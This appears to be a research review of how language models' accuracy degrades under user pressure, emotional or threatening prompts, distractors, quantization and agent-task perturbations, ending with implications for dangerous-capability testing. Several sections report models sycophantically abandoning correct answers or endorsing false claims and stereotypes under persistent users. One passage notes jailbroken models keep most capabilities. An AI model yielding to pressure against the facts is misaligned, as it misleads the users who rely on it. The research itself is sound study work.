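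Researchers call this tendency to give in to users sycophancy. But a model is sometimes right to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong one after receiving evidence.

### Several turns with a cooperative user

Models can do worse in a conversation even when nobody is hostile. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics. In one version, the model received the whole instruction at once, and in another, a simulated user revealed it piece by piece. For example, the user first asked how long it would take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and later mentioned that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two to melting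 every 15 minutes.

Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, a retention of 72%. Elsewhere the paper gives the relative loss as 35% and 39%, so its exact size is uncertain. The user never disputed an answer, and the conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so the model often had several chances.

The best conversations went nearly as well as before, but the gap between the best and worst attempts at the same task grew a lot. Fatigue also makes performance more variable, but this drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, before work could have built up. The models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it.

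Later work suggests that the models had not lost the skill. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop in performance to misunderstandings about what the user wants. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to piecemeal instructions as they already responded to complete ones. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance, without a stronger model to teach them.

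A study of how hostile users affect an AI's performance needs a matched conversation without the hostility. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to pressure a drop in performance caused by the conversation having several turns.

### Disputing an answer

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models four-option questions and replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The effect of this challenge depended on how much the model could write before answering again.

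| Model | Longest reply, in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then:

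change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so with long replies its score rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points. A model with a higher starting score has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so the same challenge can raise scores on a hard test and lower them on an easy one.

The gains may come mostly from extra reasoning, so they don't show that being challenged helps. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning, and Lee did not test what happened if they could reason without a challenge. Qwen3-4B also gave way under challenge, abandoning 11.3% of the right answers to which it had initially assigned a probability of at least 90%.

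When users object to a model's answer, they often supply their own. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the objection from the supplied answer and found that the supplied answer accounted for most of the changes in models' answers. On short factual questions, models often switched to whatever answer the user named, right or wrong. An objection without an alternative made some models drop right answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones.

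Qwen2.5-7B got 81 questions wrong and repeated its mistake when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of these answers. Starting a new chat fixed none; a fresh context can remove pressure, but it can't provide a fact the model never knew. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

Models differ greatly in how often they change their answers under pressure. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), an objection with no content changed 0.8% of Gemma 2 9B's answers, 10.7% of Mistral 7B's and 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's, on questions that passed the study's screening. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that models changed their answers to as many as 10% to 20% of questions when a simulated student suggested an answer.

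*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) gives the best-controlled results for recent commercial models. Huang and Zhang compared each conversation with a copy that left out only the user's objection. The first set of questions asked whether someone's action in a short story was morally wrong. The table shows how much more often four models switched sides when the user either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly doubted the answer without giving an opinion.

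| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across ten models, susceptibility to opinions barely correlated with susceptibility to doubts, so a single "sycophancy" score would be misleading. Insults moved the models less than civil objections did. Claude Opus 5 gave way to neither the opinion nor the mild doubt, even on stories where its own answers varied.

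The researchers didn't treat either answer to the moral questions as correct, so switching sides was not necessarily a mistake. For this reason they also used arithmetic problems, on which two Claude models behaved very differently. Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies without pressure, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections. Between 85% and 94% of the recalculated answers were right. Haiku 4.5 often switched without recalculating, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Counting changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's concessions.

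### Pressing for 25 turns

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who made a new argument every turn. The user defended either a false factual claim, as in the traffic-light conversation, or a stereotype. Each tested model had 100 conversations of each kind, and each conversation ended when the tested model endorsed the false claim or after 25 turns. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tested model endorsed the claim.

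| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include between 2 and 8 conversations per model in which it failed to state the correct fact at the start.

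These totals would rise even if a model were no more likely to give way at turn 25 than at turn 2, just as long tasks fail more often at a constant per-step reliability, so they don't show that the user wore the models down. A better test is how often a model gave way in conversations where it had not already done so. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way in 20 of 75 such conversations in turns 6 to 10 (27%) and 8 of 55 in turns 11 to 15 (15%). Claude's rate fell from 34% to 21% over the same turns.

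These falling rates don't prove that the models grew more resistant, because the conversations in which they were easiest to persuade ended first. Gemini's rate rose early on, from about half of the conversations in the first five turns to 42 of the remaining 49 in the next five. Pressure building up could explain this rise, but Tang and colleagues had no 25-turn conversations with a neutral user for comparison.

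The models often still had the right answer when they gave in. In the false-fact conversations where the model's reasoning at that point was available, the reasoning included the correct fact 83% of the time for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% for Claude. This suggests that in many cases the models had become less willing to state the fact, though a model can mention a fact in its reasoning and still be persuaded that it is wrong.

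The results also depend on the skill of the simulated user. DeepSeek accepted false factual claims in 50% of conversations by turn 5 when the user adapted to its replies, compared with 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and judged the replies. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

### When the pressure stops

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether seven small open models return to their original answers to multiple-choice questions after a user pushes them towards a wrong answer and then asks them to ignore that pressure. Recovery varied widely. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% before the pressure, 92% during it and 75% after the request to ignore it. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the wrong answer went from 10% to 93%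 and back to 11%.

Shnaidman also tried having the user admit the claim was wrong. This restored normal performance in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and test, by a strict standard that covered accuracy and confidence. Removing the pressure from the conversation restored it in all 14, but that was almost guaranteed because the prompt was then nearly the same as before the pressure. The result for the user's admission is more informative, although partial recoveries count as failures under the strict standard.

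In five badly affected combinations, the wrong answer still had an average of 46 percentage points of extra probability after the model was asked to ignore the pressure. Deleting the most forceful message lowered this to 41 points, and deleting the next most forceful too lowered it to 28. It reached zero only when all the pressure was removed. The record also contained the model's own wrong answers, which may have made further wrong answers more likely, as wrong sums did in the running-total task.

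Waiting would not have helped these models, because the text stays the same however long the user pauses. Accuracy across all the combinations was 37% after a simple request to ignore the pressure, but adding reliable evidence raised it to 93%, even with the full history still in place. Shnaidman built this evidence from the tests' correct answers, so real users may not achieve the same recovery. The models also answered without reasoning, and larger models that reason may recover more easily.

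### Threats, urgency and emotion

Emotional language usually has little effect on accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before otherwise identical questions. On school mathematics, this changed four models' scores by −1.8 to +0.5 points. Paraphrasing the prompts lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points, so rewording had more effect than adding emotion. Stronger emotions made little further difference on medical questions. Effects were larger on questions about social situations, but their direction varied between models.

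Other studies report small effects or none. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), accuracy changed by about 2% at most, and angry messages written by people changed it by 0.1%. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that promising money had no effect on accuracy.

Rudeness has no consistent effect on accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate with rude prompts than with polite ones. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 89.0% with rude prompts and 88.6% with flattering ones, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A different paper, *Mind Your Tone: Does Tone Alter LLM Performance?* (2026), found that some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better with rude prompts. But in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), very rude prompts slightly lowered the philosophy scores of GPT-4o mini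 and Llama 4 Scout, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was fairly stable.

A model's self-reported motivation can change without its performance changing. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), an attempt to make Mistral 7B feel guilty raised its self-reported motivation from 81 to 90, but its performance score stayed at 5.1. A threat of punishment lowered the score slightly, to 5.0. In people, too, how tired they feel can change independently of how well they perform.

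Threats can affect how readily a model guesses. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models to label people's occupations using only a short text. Some texts named a celebrity but gave no clue to their occupation. One, for example, said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden. The correct label for these texts was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's real occupation 17.0% of the time. Warning the model that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised this rate to 25.7%, and telling it instead to work as fast as possible raised it to 20.0%.

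Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never guessed, with or without the threat or time pressure. When the text contradicted what the models remembered, all three followed the text. The threat made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to answer without evidence, perhaps because the model interpreted "accuracy" as being right about the world. Its ability to read and recall facts had not declined, since nearly all its guesses were true of the celebrity.

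Telling a model that good performance is important can improve its writing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), judges compared pieces such as essays and grant abstracts written with and without such a message, and preferred those written with it 76.8% of the time. Of the results here, this is the closest to people making an extra effort, and it suggests that models do not always produce their best writing in response to ordinary prompts.

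Emotional appeals may also work better in an argument than in a single question. In the 25-turn conversations, the model's position weakened on 44% of turns with an emotional appeal, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

### Deliberate confusion and bypassed safeguards

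Irrelevant text can appear by accident, or an opponent can insert it to cause mistakes. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) gives an example in which three women wear 4-inch heels and three wear 2-inch heels, so the average heel height is 3 inches. The researchers inserted stray words, including "twelve blond" before "4 inch heels". Zephyr 7B, a small model, then counted twelve blonde women and answered 3.2. This is partly a reading problem, because an inserted number can make the question unclear.

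Some people try to bypass the safeguards that stop models from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic's study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when safeguards were bypassed, the weakest model lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance and the strongest lost 7.7%, with larger losses in reasoning than in recall. Nikolić and colleagues had found larger losses in 2025.

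## Do all skills degrade together?

Jailbreaking a model harms its reasoning more than its recall. It may damage reasoning specifically, or it may weaken the whole model slightly, with reasoning the first skill to show it. It is also unclear whether long inputs, distractors and low numerical precision damage particular skills or the whole model. If all the losses share one cause, testing a few skills would show roughly how far the others have fallen, but if each condition does its own kind of damage, researchers have to test each skill under each condition.

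AI models have something like general intelligence in the statistical sense, meaning that a model that does well on one kind of test tends to do well on others. This pattern seems to favour a common cause of degradation, but it comes from comparing different models, so it can't show what happens to one model when its conditions get worse.

### The general factor across models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single ability, now called the general factor, contributed to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests.

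Researchers look for such a factor with factor analysis. They start with a table of models and test scores, put all the tests on the same scale, and calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated. Then they suppose that each model has one hidden score, G, and that:

score on test j = a_j × G + a part specific to test j

The test's loading, a_j, measures how closely the test follows G. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. The analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once. Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variation that G accounts for.

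*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Part of this factor reflects progress over time. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so mixing generations makes scores on any two tests correlate. With 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component, which is closely related to the general factor, accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after he removed the average improvement over time. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard and found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the common variation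 from 74.5% to about 60%. The general factor therefore also reflects differences between models of the same age.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation dropped from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But the later group contained only four models, which can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests were unrelated. Models from the same period also tend to be closer in overall ability, which weakens correlations between tests even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before. When Krakauer pooled all the models, the share stayed above 90%.

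Smaller factors may exist beneath the general one. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he interpreted this as specialization. But five equally related tests that share only one factor would give almost the same average, because removing the first component would leave every pair with a correlation of −0.25. Two pairs that kept strong positive correlations are better evidence of smaller factors: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53).

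*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, though the separate factors alone did almost as well. Many of the models were modified copies of a few base models, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

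### Levels and changes

All these studies compare different models' performance levels under good conditions, but degradation is a change within one model. The table gives invented scores for three models to show how different the two can be.

| Model | Skill | Good conditions | With distractors | At low precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mathematics | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Small | Recall | 55% | 55% | 35% |
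| Medium | Mathematics | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Medium | Recall | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Large | Mathematics | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Large | Recall | 95% | 95% | 75% |

Under good conditions, and in each of the other two columns, the two skills are perfectly correlated across models, so one factor accounts for all of the variation within each column. But distractors harm only mathematics and low precision harms only recall, so you can't infer the damage to one skill from the damage to the other.

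Skills can be correlated across a population without degrading together in an individual. For example, running speed and vocabulary both increase with age, so they are correlated across the children in a school, but a sprained ankle slows a child down without affecting her vocabulary. People's cognitive skills also share a general factor, but missing a night's sleep doesn't impair them all equally.

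### One cause or several

To test for a common cause, we need to measure losses directly. Let d(s, c) be the fall in the log-odds of a right answer for skill s under condition c. If one common cause produces all the losses, then:

d(s, c) = λ(s) × g(c)

Here g(c) is the severity of the condition and λ(s) is the vulnerability of the skill. Suppose recall has a vulnerability of 1 and mathematics has 2. A mild condition with a severity of 0.3 then lowers recall by 0.3 and mathematics by 0.6, while a harsh one with a severity of 0.9 lowers them by 0.9 and 1.8. Mathematics always drops twice as much as recall, and the ranking of skills by how much they drop is the same under every condition. If the damage is specific, mathematics can drop most under one condition and recall under another.

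The skill that appears to degrade more can depend on whether we measure the loss in points, as a fraction of the original score, or in log-odds. Comparing two conditions on the same skill avoids this problem, because the lower score is lower on every scale. If all skills degrade through a common cause, the condition that harms one skill more should harm every skill more. If padding lowers a mathematics score more than typos do, but typos lower a programming score more than padding does, no single ranking of the two conditions by severity can fit both results.

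This test works only if the effects are large compared with the variation between runs. Even then, it can't prove a single cause, because separate causes could happen to harm skills in the same order.

### Why longer tasks look more fragile

A condition that degrades all skills equally can seem to affect some more than others if the tasks used to test them differ in length. Suppose a condition lowers a model's per-step reliability from 0.99 to 0.97 on every kind of work. Success on a one-step task falls from 99% to 97%, while success on a 50-step task falls from 61% (0.99^50) to 22% (0.97^50). If the short task tests recall and the long one tests reasoning, the condition will seem to harm reasoning far more than recall, even though it reduced reliability by the same amount at every step.

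Using log-odds reduces the gap but doesn't remove it, since the loss is 1.1 on the short task and 1.7 on the long one. A better check is to take the logarithm of each success rate, which triples in both tasks, from −0.010 to −0.030 on the short one and from −0.50 to −1.52 on the long one. If tasks differ only in length, a condition should multiply this logarithm by the same factor in all of them.

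Studies of quantization probably often find uneven losses across skills even when the damage to each step is equal. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that compression lowered scores by about 3.7% in law and psychology, roughly half the loss in the worst-affected subjects, and concludes that recall withstands compression better than multi-step logic does. But equal damage to every step would produce a similar pattern if the harder-hit subjects need more steps.

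Recall can also be the longer task, as when a model must recite a passage exactly. When Sasi compressed a 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits, the average number of tokens it recited before its first mistake fell from about 28 out of 32 to about 12. A drop in accuracy per token from roughly 99.2% to 93% could explain this.

If a condition lowers reliability equally at every step, longer tasks always lose more log-odds than shorter ones. A large gap between two skills may therefore only reflect the length of the tasks used to test them. It is better evidence of damage to specific skills if one skill degrades more under one condition and the other degrades more under another.

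### The conditions and skills compared

The next table shows retention for four groups of skills, with multiple-choice results corrected for guessing. The first three rows use results from Du and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues. The rest use results from Romanou and colleagues, who tested programming and school mathematics under several changes to the prompt. "Word errors" include typos, stray spaces and missing words. "Padding" means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and "added text" includes personas, emotional phrases and explanations.

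| Condition | Model | Knowledge | Mathematics or reasoning | Programming | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 masked filler tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 48% | 13% | – |
| Distractor similar to the question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 95% | – | 34% |
| 3-bit weights | Qwen3 8B | 77% | 77% | – | – |
| Word errors | Qwen3 32B | – | 77% | 2% | – |
| Padding | Qwen3 32B | – | 31% | 83% | – |
| Added text | Qwen3 32B | – | 83% | 48% | – |
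| Word errors | Llama 3.3 70B | – | 94% | 4% | – |
| Padding | Llama 3.3 70B | – | 92% | 77% | – |
| Added text | Llama 3.3 70B | – | 122% | 85% | – |

The first three rows differ too much in their models and questions to test either hypothesis. The table omits long tasks because no study measured several skills on them in a comparable way. When tools fail, scores depend heavily on whether the task needs the broken tool, so they are weak evidence about which skills are fragile.

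The Qwen3 32B rows allow a fairer test, and they are inconsistent with a single cause. Word errors lowered programming performance by 4.2 in log-odds, while padding lowered it by only 0.3. The order reversed in mathematics, where padding lowered performance by 2.0 and word errors by 0.6.

Some of the programming loss came from the models copying word errors from the prompt into their code. They produced lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run even though the logic is right. But even without the word errors, added text harmed programming more than padding did, while the opposite was true for mathematics.

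The mathematics scores were surprisingly low even without any changes to the prompt. Qwen scored 65% on GSM8K and Llama 54%, while Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored 71% in the experiments by Du and colleagues. Formatting or grading problems may have affected the scores, and padding could have made those problems worse. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once. Llama's programming score fell more than its mathematics score under all three conditions, which a common cause could explain. Overall, these results favour damage to specific skills, but the clear reversal comes from one model.

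The same study compared models across six multiple-choice benchmarks, and again, which model lost more depended on the change to the prompt. Adding quotation marks around the prompt lowered GPT-5's score by 0.8 points and Qwen3 8B's by 16.5. Rephrasing the question lowered GPT-5's score by 4.6 points and Qwen3 8B's by only 0.4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these are not its best results. *LANTERN* (2026) also found that the size of the loss depended on both the change and the benchmark, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

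The same condition can cause general damage in one model and specific damage in another. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether small models could use rare words in their writing and define them. When compressed to about 2 bits, Qwen2.5 3B fell from 92% to zero on using the words and from 89% to zero on defining them. Other models kept using the words but could no longer define them.

### AgentPerturb

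Agents offer a more realistic test, because one job can require reading, planning, calculation and tool use. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents, which covers professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which covers long jobs in ordinary software.

The researchers made 12 altered versions of each task. In each one, they removed needed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the descriptions of the tools. A second model checked that the goal was unchanged and the agent could still reach it.

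In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying another. It had to subtract the price multiple paid for the target, 4.5, from the buyer's own multiple, 17.1, and multiply the difference by earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. In the altered version, the researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes, although it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent multiplied 4.5 by $466 million and answered $2,097 million. Its arithmetic was correct, but it had not noticed that a number was missing.

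The table shows each model's score on the original tasks, its average score on the altered ones, and the loss as a share of the original score.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Loss | Toolathlon | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
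| Hunyuan 3 High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |

Hunyuan 3 High and Qwen3.8 Max had the same original score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen lost almost three times as much. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest original score and the largest loss. The models' losses on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

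The most harmful kind of alteration also differed between the benchmarks, so no single ranking of severity fits both. In the five models with detailed results, changes to the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, and the worst type of change was adding irrelevant information. On Toolathlon, changes to the user's request did the most damage, and the worst type of change was removing needed information.

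Noise probably exaggerates these differences. The researchers did not rerun the original tasks to measure how much scores vary by chance, and 25 tasks is a small baseline. GLM-5.2 completed four of the original Toolathlon tasks. If it had completed three, its loss would have been 41% instead of 56%. Kimi K3's tiny loss on APEX-Agents also looks suspicious, because its original score was 28 points below that of the older Kimi K2.6. If that original score was low by chance, the measured loss would be too small.

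One analysis seems to support a shared weakness. Xu and colleagues tested whether the 12 kinds of alteration harmed the same tasks in the same models. After they adjusted for each model's overall level and its score on the original version of the task, kinds that affected the same place had an average correlation of 0.45, and kinds that shared neither the place nor the type of change still had a correlation of 0.39.

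But harmless alterations could also produce correlations like these. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing one task and a 55% chance of completing another, and happens to complete both originals. It is then more likely to fail the second task in each of the 12 altered versions, even if the alterations have no effect. Adjusting for a single original run of each task can't remove this difference, because both runs succeeded. The correlations may therefore reflect which tasks are hard for a model, as well as which are fragile.

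Agents can also use more tokens to reach the same result. When Hunyuan 3 High succeeded on altered tasks, it used 73% more tokens on average. A few very long runs caused the increase, and the typical run used about as many tokens as before. This is a little like a person working harder to hide fatigue, though some of the extra tokens came from repeated guesses at how to call a tool.

### Robustness as a result of mastery

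*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera et al., 2026) argues that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it, and that different changes to the prompt are largely interchangeable forms of noise. This view is much closer to a common-cause explanation. In the formula, a skill's vulnerability λ(s) would depend on how well the model has learned it, and conditions would differ only in severity.

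The researchers tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 ways, with changes such as paraphrases, random characters and different temperature settings, and called a model robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, for example, models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer all 24 times on 81% to 94% of the questions.

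Some of this relationship is built in, because a model that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often 24 answers would agree if mistakes were random, which came to between 33% and 54% for the film reviews. But any model makes more mistakes on hard questions, so its answers will agree more often than this calculation predicts. A ceiling effect also hides losses on easy tasks.

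The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from inside the models. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, rewrote 500 MMLU questions in six ways, for example by adding a red herring or changing the sentence structure. Qwen3 32B answered 399 of the originals correctly and then got 193 of their 2,394 rewritten versions wrong. The researchers predicted these failures from three measurements:

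- how far the right option had led the nearest wrong one on the original question;
- how much the rewrite changed the model's internal state;
- how much that change grew over the next few layers.

They fitted the prediction to five kinds of rewrite and tested it on the sixth, using new questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B, so it also worked for kinds of rewrite it had not been fitted to. Much of its success came from the first measurement, which scored 0.869 for Qwen in an earlier analysis. Whatever the disturbance, the questions a model only just gets right are the first to go wrong. This is good evidence that robustness depends on mastery.

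The rewrites may not all have done the same damage. When Hu and colleagues rearranged the answer options, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites caused a mistake in only one of the four orders they tried, and none caused a mistake in all four. The internal change that pushed a model towards a wrong answer depended on the question and even on its layout. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that six ways of corrupting text left different patterns in models' outputs and internal states, although it tested only small, old models.

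These findings conflict with AgentPerturb less than they first appear to. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested mild changes that kept the meaning of short questions, and warn that their conclusions may not hold for tool use or strong attacks. When a model can only just answer a question, almost any small change to it may make the model fail. Removing a number that an agent needs is a different problem, because the agent has to notice that the number is missing before its skill at the calculation can help. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed the original APEX-Agents tasks better than any other model, but in 27 of the 30 failures that Xu and colleagues examined across both benchmarks, it never mentioned that anything might be wrong.

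A common cause could therefore plausibly explain why different skills degrade after small changes in wording. Across the broader set of conditions, the evidence favours several causes, and how well a model performs a task under good conditions poorly predicts how much its performance will drop under worse ones.

### Comparison with the human order

Sleep loss harms people's simple attention most and their reasoning least. No similar order holds across the conditions that degrade AI models, and where studies do find one, it is often the reverse of the human order. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, for example, models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they looked up one number at a time, but failed when they had to combine several operations.

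Sleep loss seems to impair reasoning least, even though a reasoning problem usually takes more steps than pressing a button when a light appears. This does not fit well with the idea that sleep loss makes every mental step a little less reliable, because reasoning should then suffer most. People may compensate by checking their work, or an interesting puzzle may help keep them alert.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models can also fail the same test for different reasons. In one test, participants search boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could consult a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on a hard version presented as images. The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember the information, while models struggle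 to use it. Misreading the images probably caused much of the problem, because GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received a written description.

The evidence for the human order of vulnerability is also limited, because it comes from sleep loss. We would need equally detailed results for long work, illness or noise to know whether people have one such order or several.

### The missing experiment

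None of these studies measures many skills under many conditions in the same models. Romanou and colleagues come closest, but they changed only the wording and layout of short prompts. AgentPerturb covers more realistic problems, but each task mixes several skills.

A better experiment could test eight skills under each of the six deployment conditions in ten models. With 500 questions per skill and one set of runs under good conditions, this would take 280,000 answers. That is manageable, given that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected about 130,000, although long tasks and agents would cost far more per answer than short questions. The questions would need to be of medium difficulty and require similar numbers of steps, and the researchers would need reruns under good conditions as a baseline.

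Researchers could also test conditions in combination, since users often face several at once. In one test by Romanou and colleagues, some pairs of small changes lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone.

The most informative step would be to match the conditions for severity. Researchers could adjust the number of distractors and the level of compression until each lowered recall by the same amount in log-odds, then measure mathematics, programming and tool use at those settings. If the losses had a common cause, each of these skills would decline as much under distractors as under compression. A single cause could not explain the losses if distractors reduced performance twice as much as compression did in mathematics, but half as much in programming.

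## What this means for tests of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a company's network or guiding a beginner through work with viruses. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. Testers usually give the model clear prompts and working tools, and often switch its safeguards off. Worse conditions lower performance on most other tasks, but that is not enough to show that these results are overestimates.

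### Why testers look for the best performance

Developers want to be able to say that a model cannot do something dangerous. A single success shows that it can, at least under the conditions of the test. A failure is good evidence of inability only after thorough elicitation, so testers try to find the model's ceiling, the highest level it can reach. (A ceiling effect, by contrast, is a limit of the test.)

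The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes its hardest range, on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI adds that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI considers even the stronger models' successes "a floor" on what they can do.

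Sometimes a failure can't be traced to one skill. The Decoder reports on an AISI comparison of open and closed models, in which a model that failed a long attack might have lacked hacking skill or been unable to stick to a long plan. AISI had not tuned the tests for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated those models.

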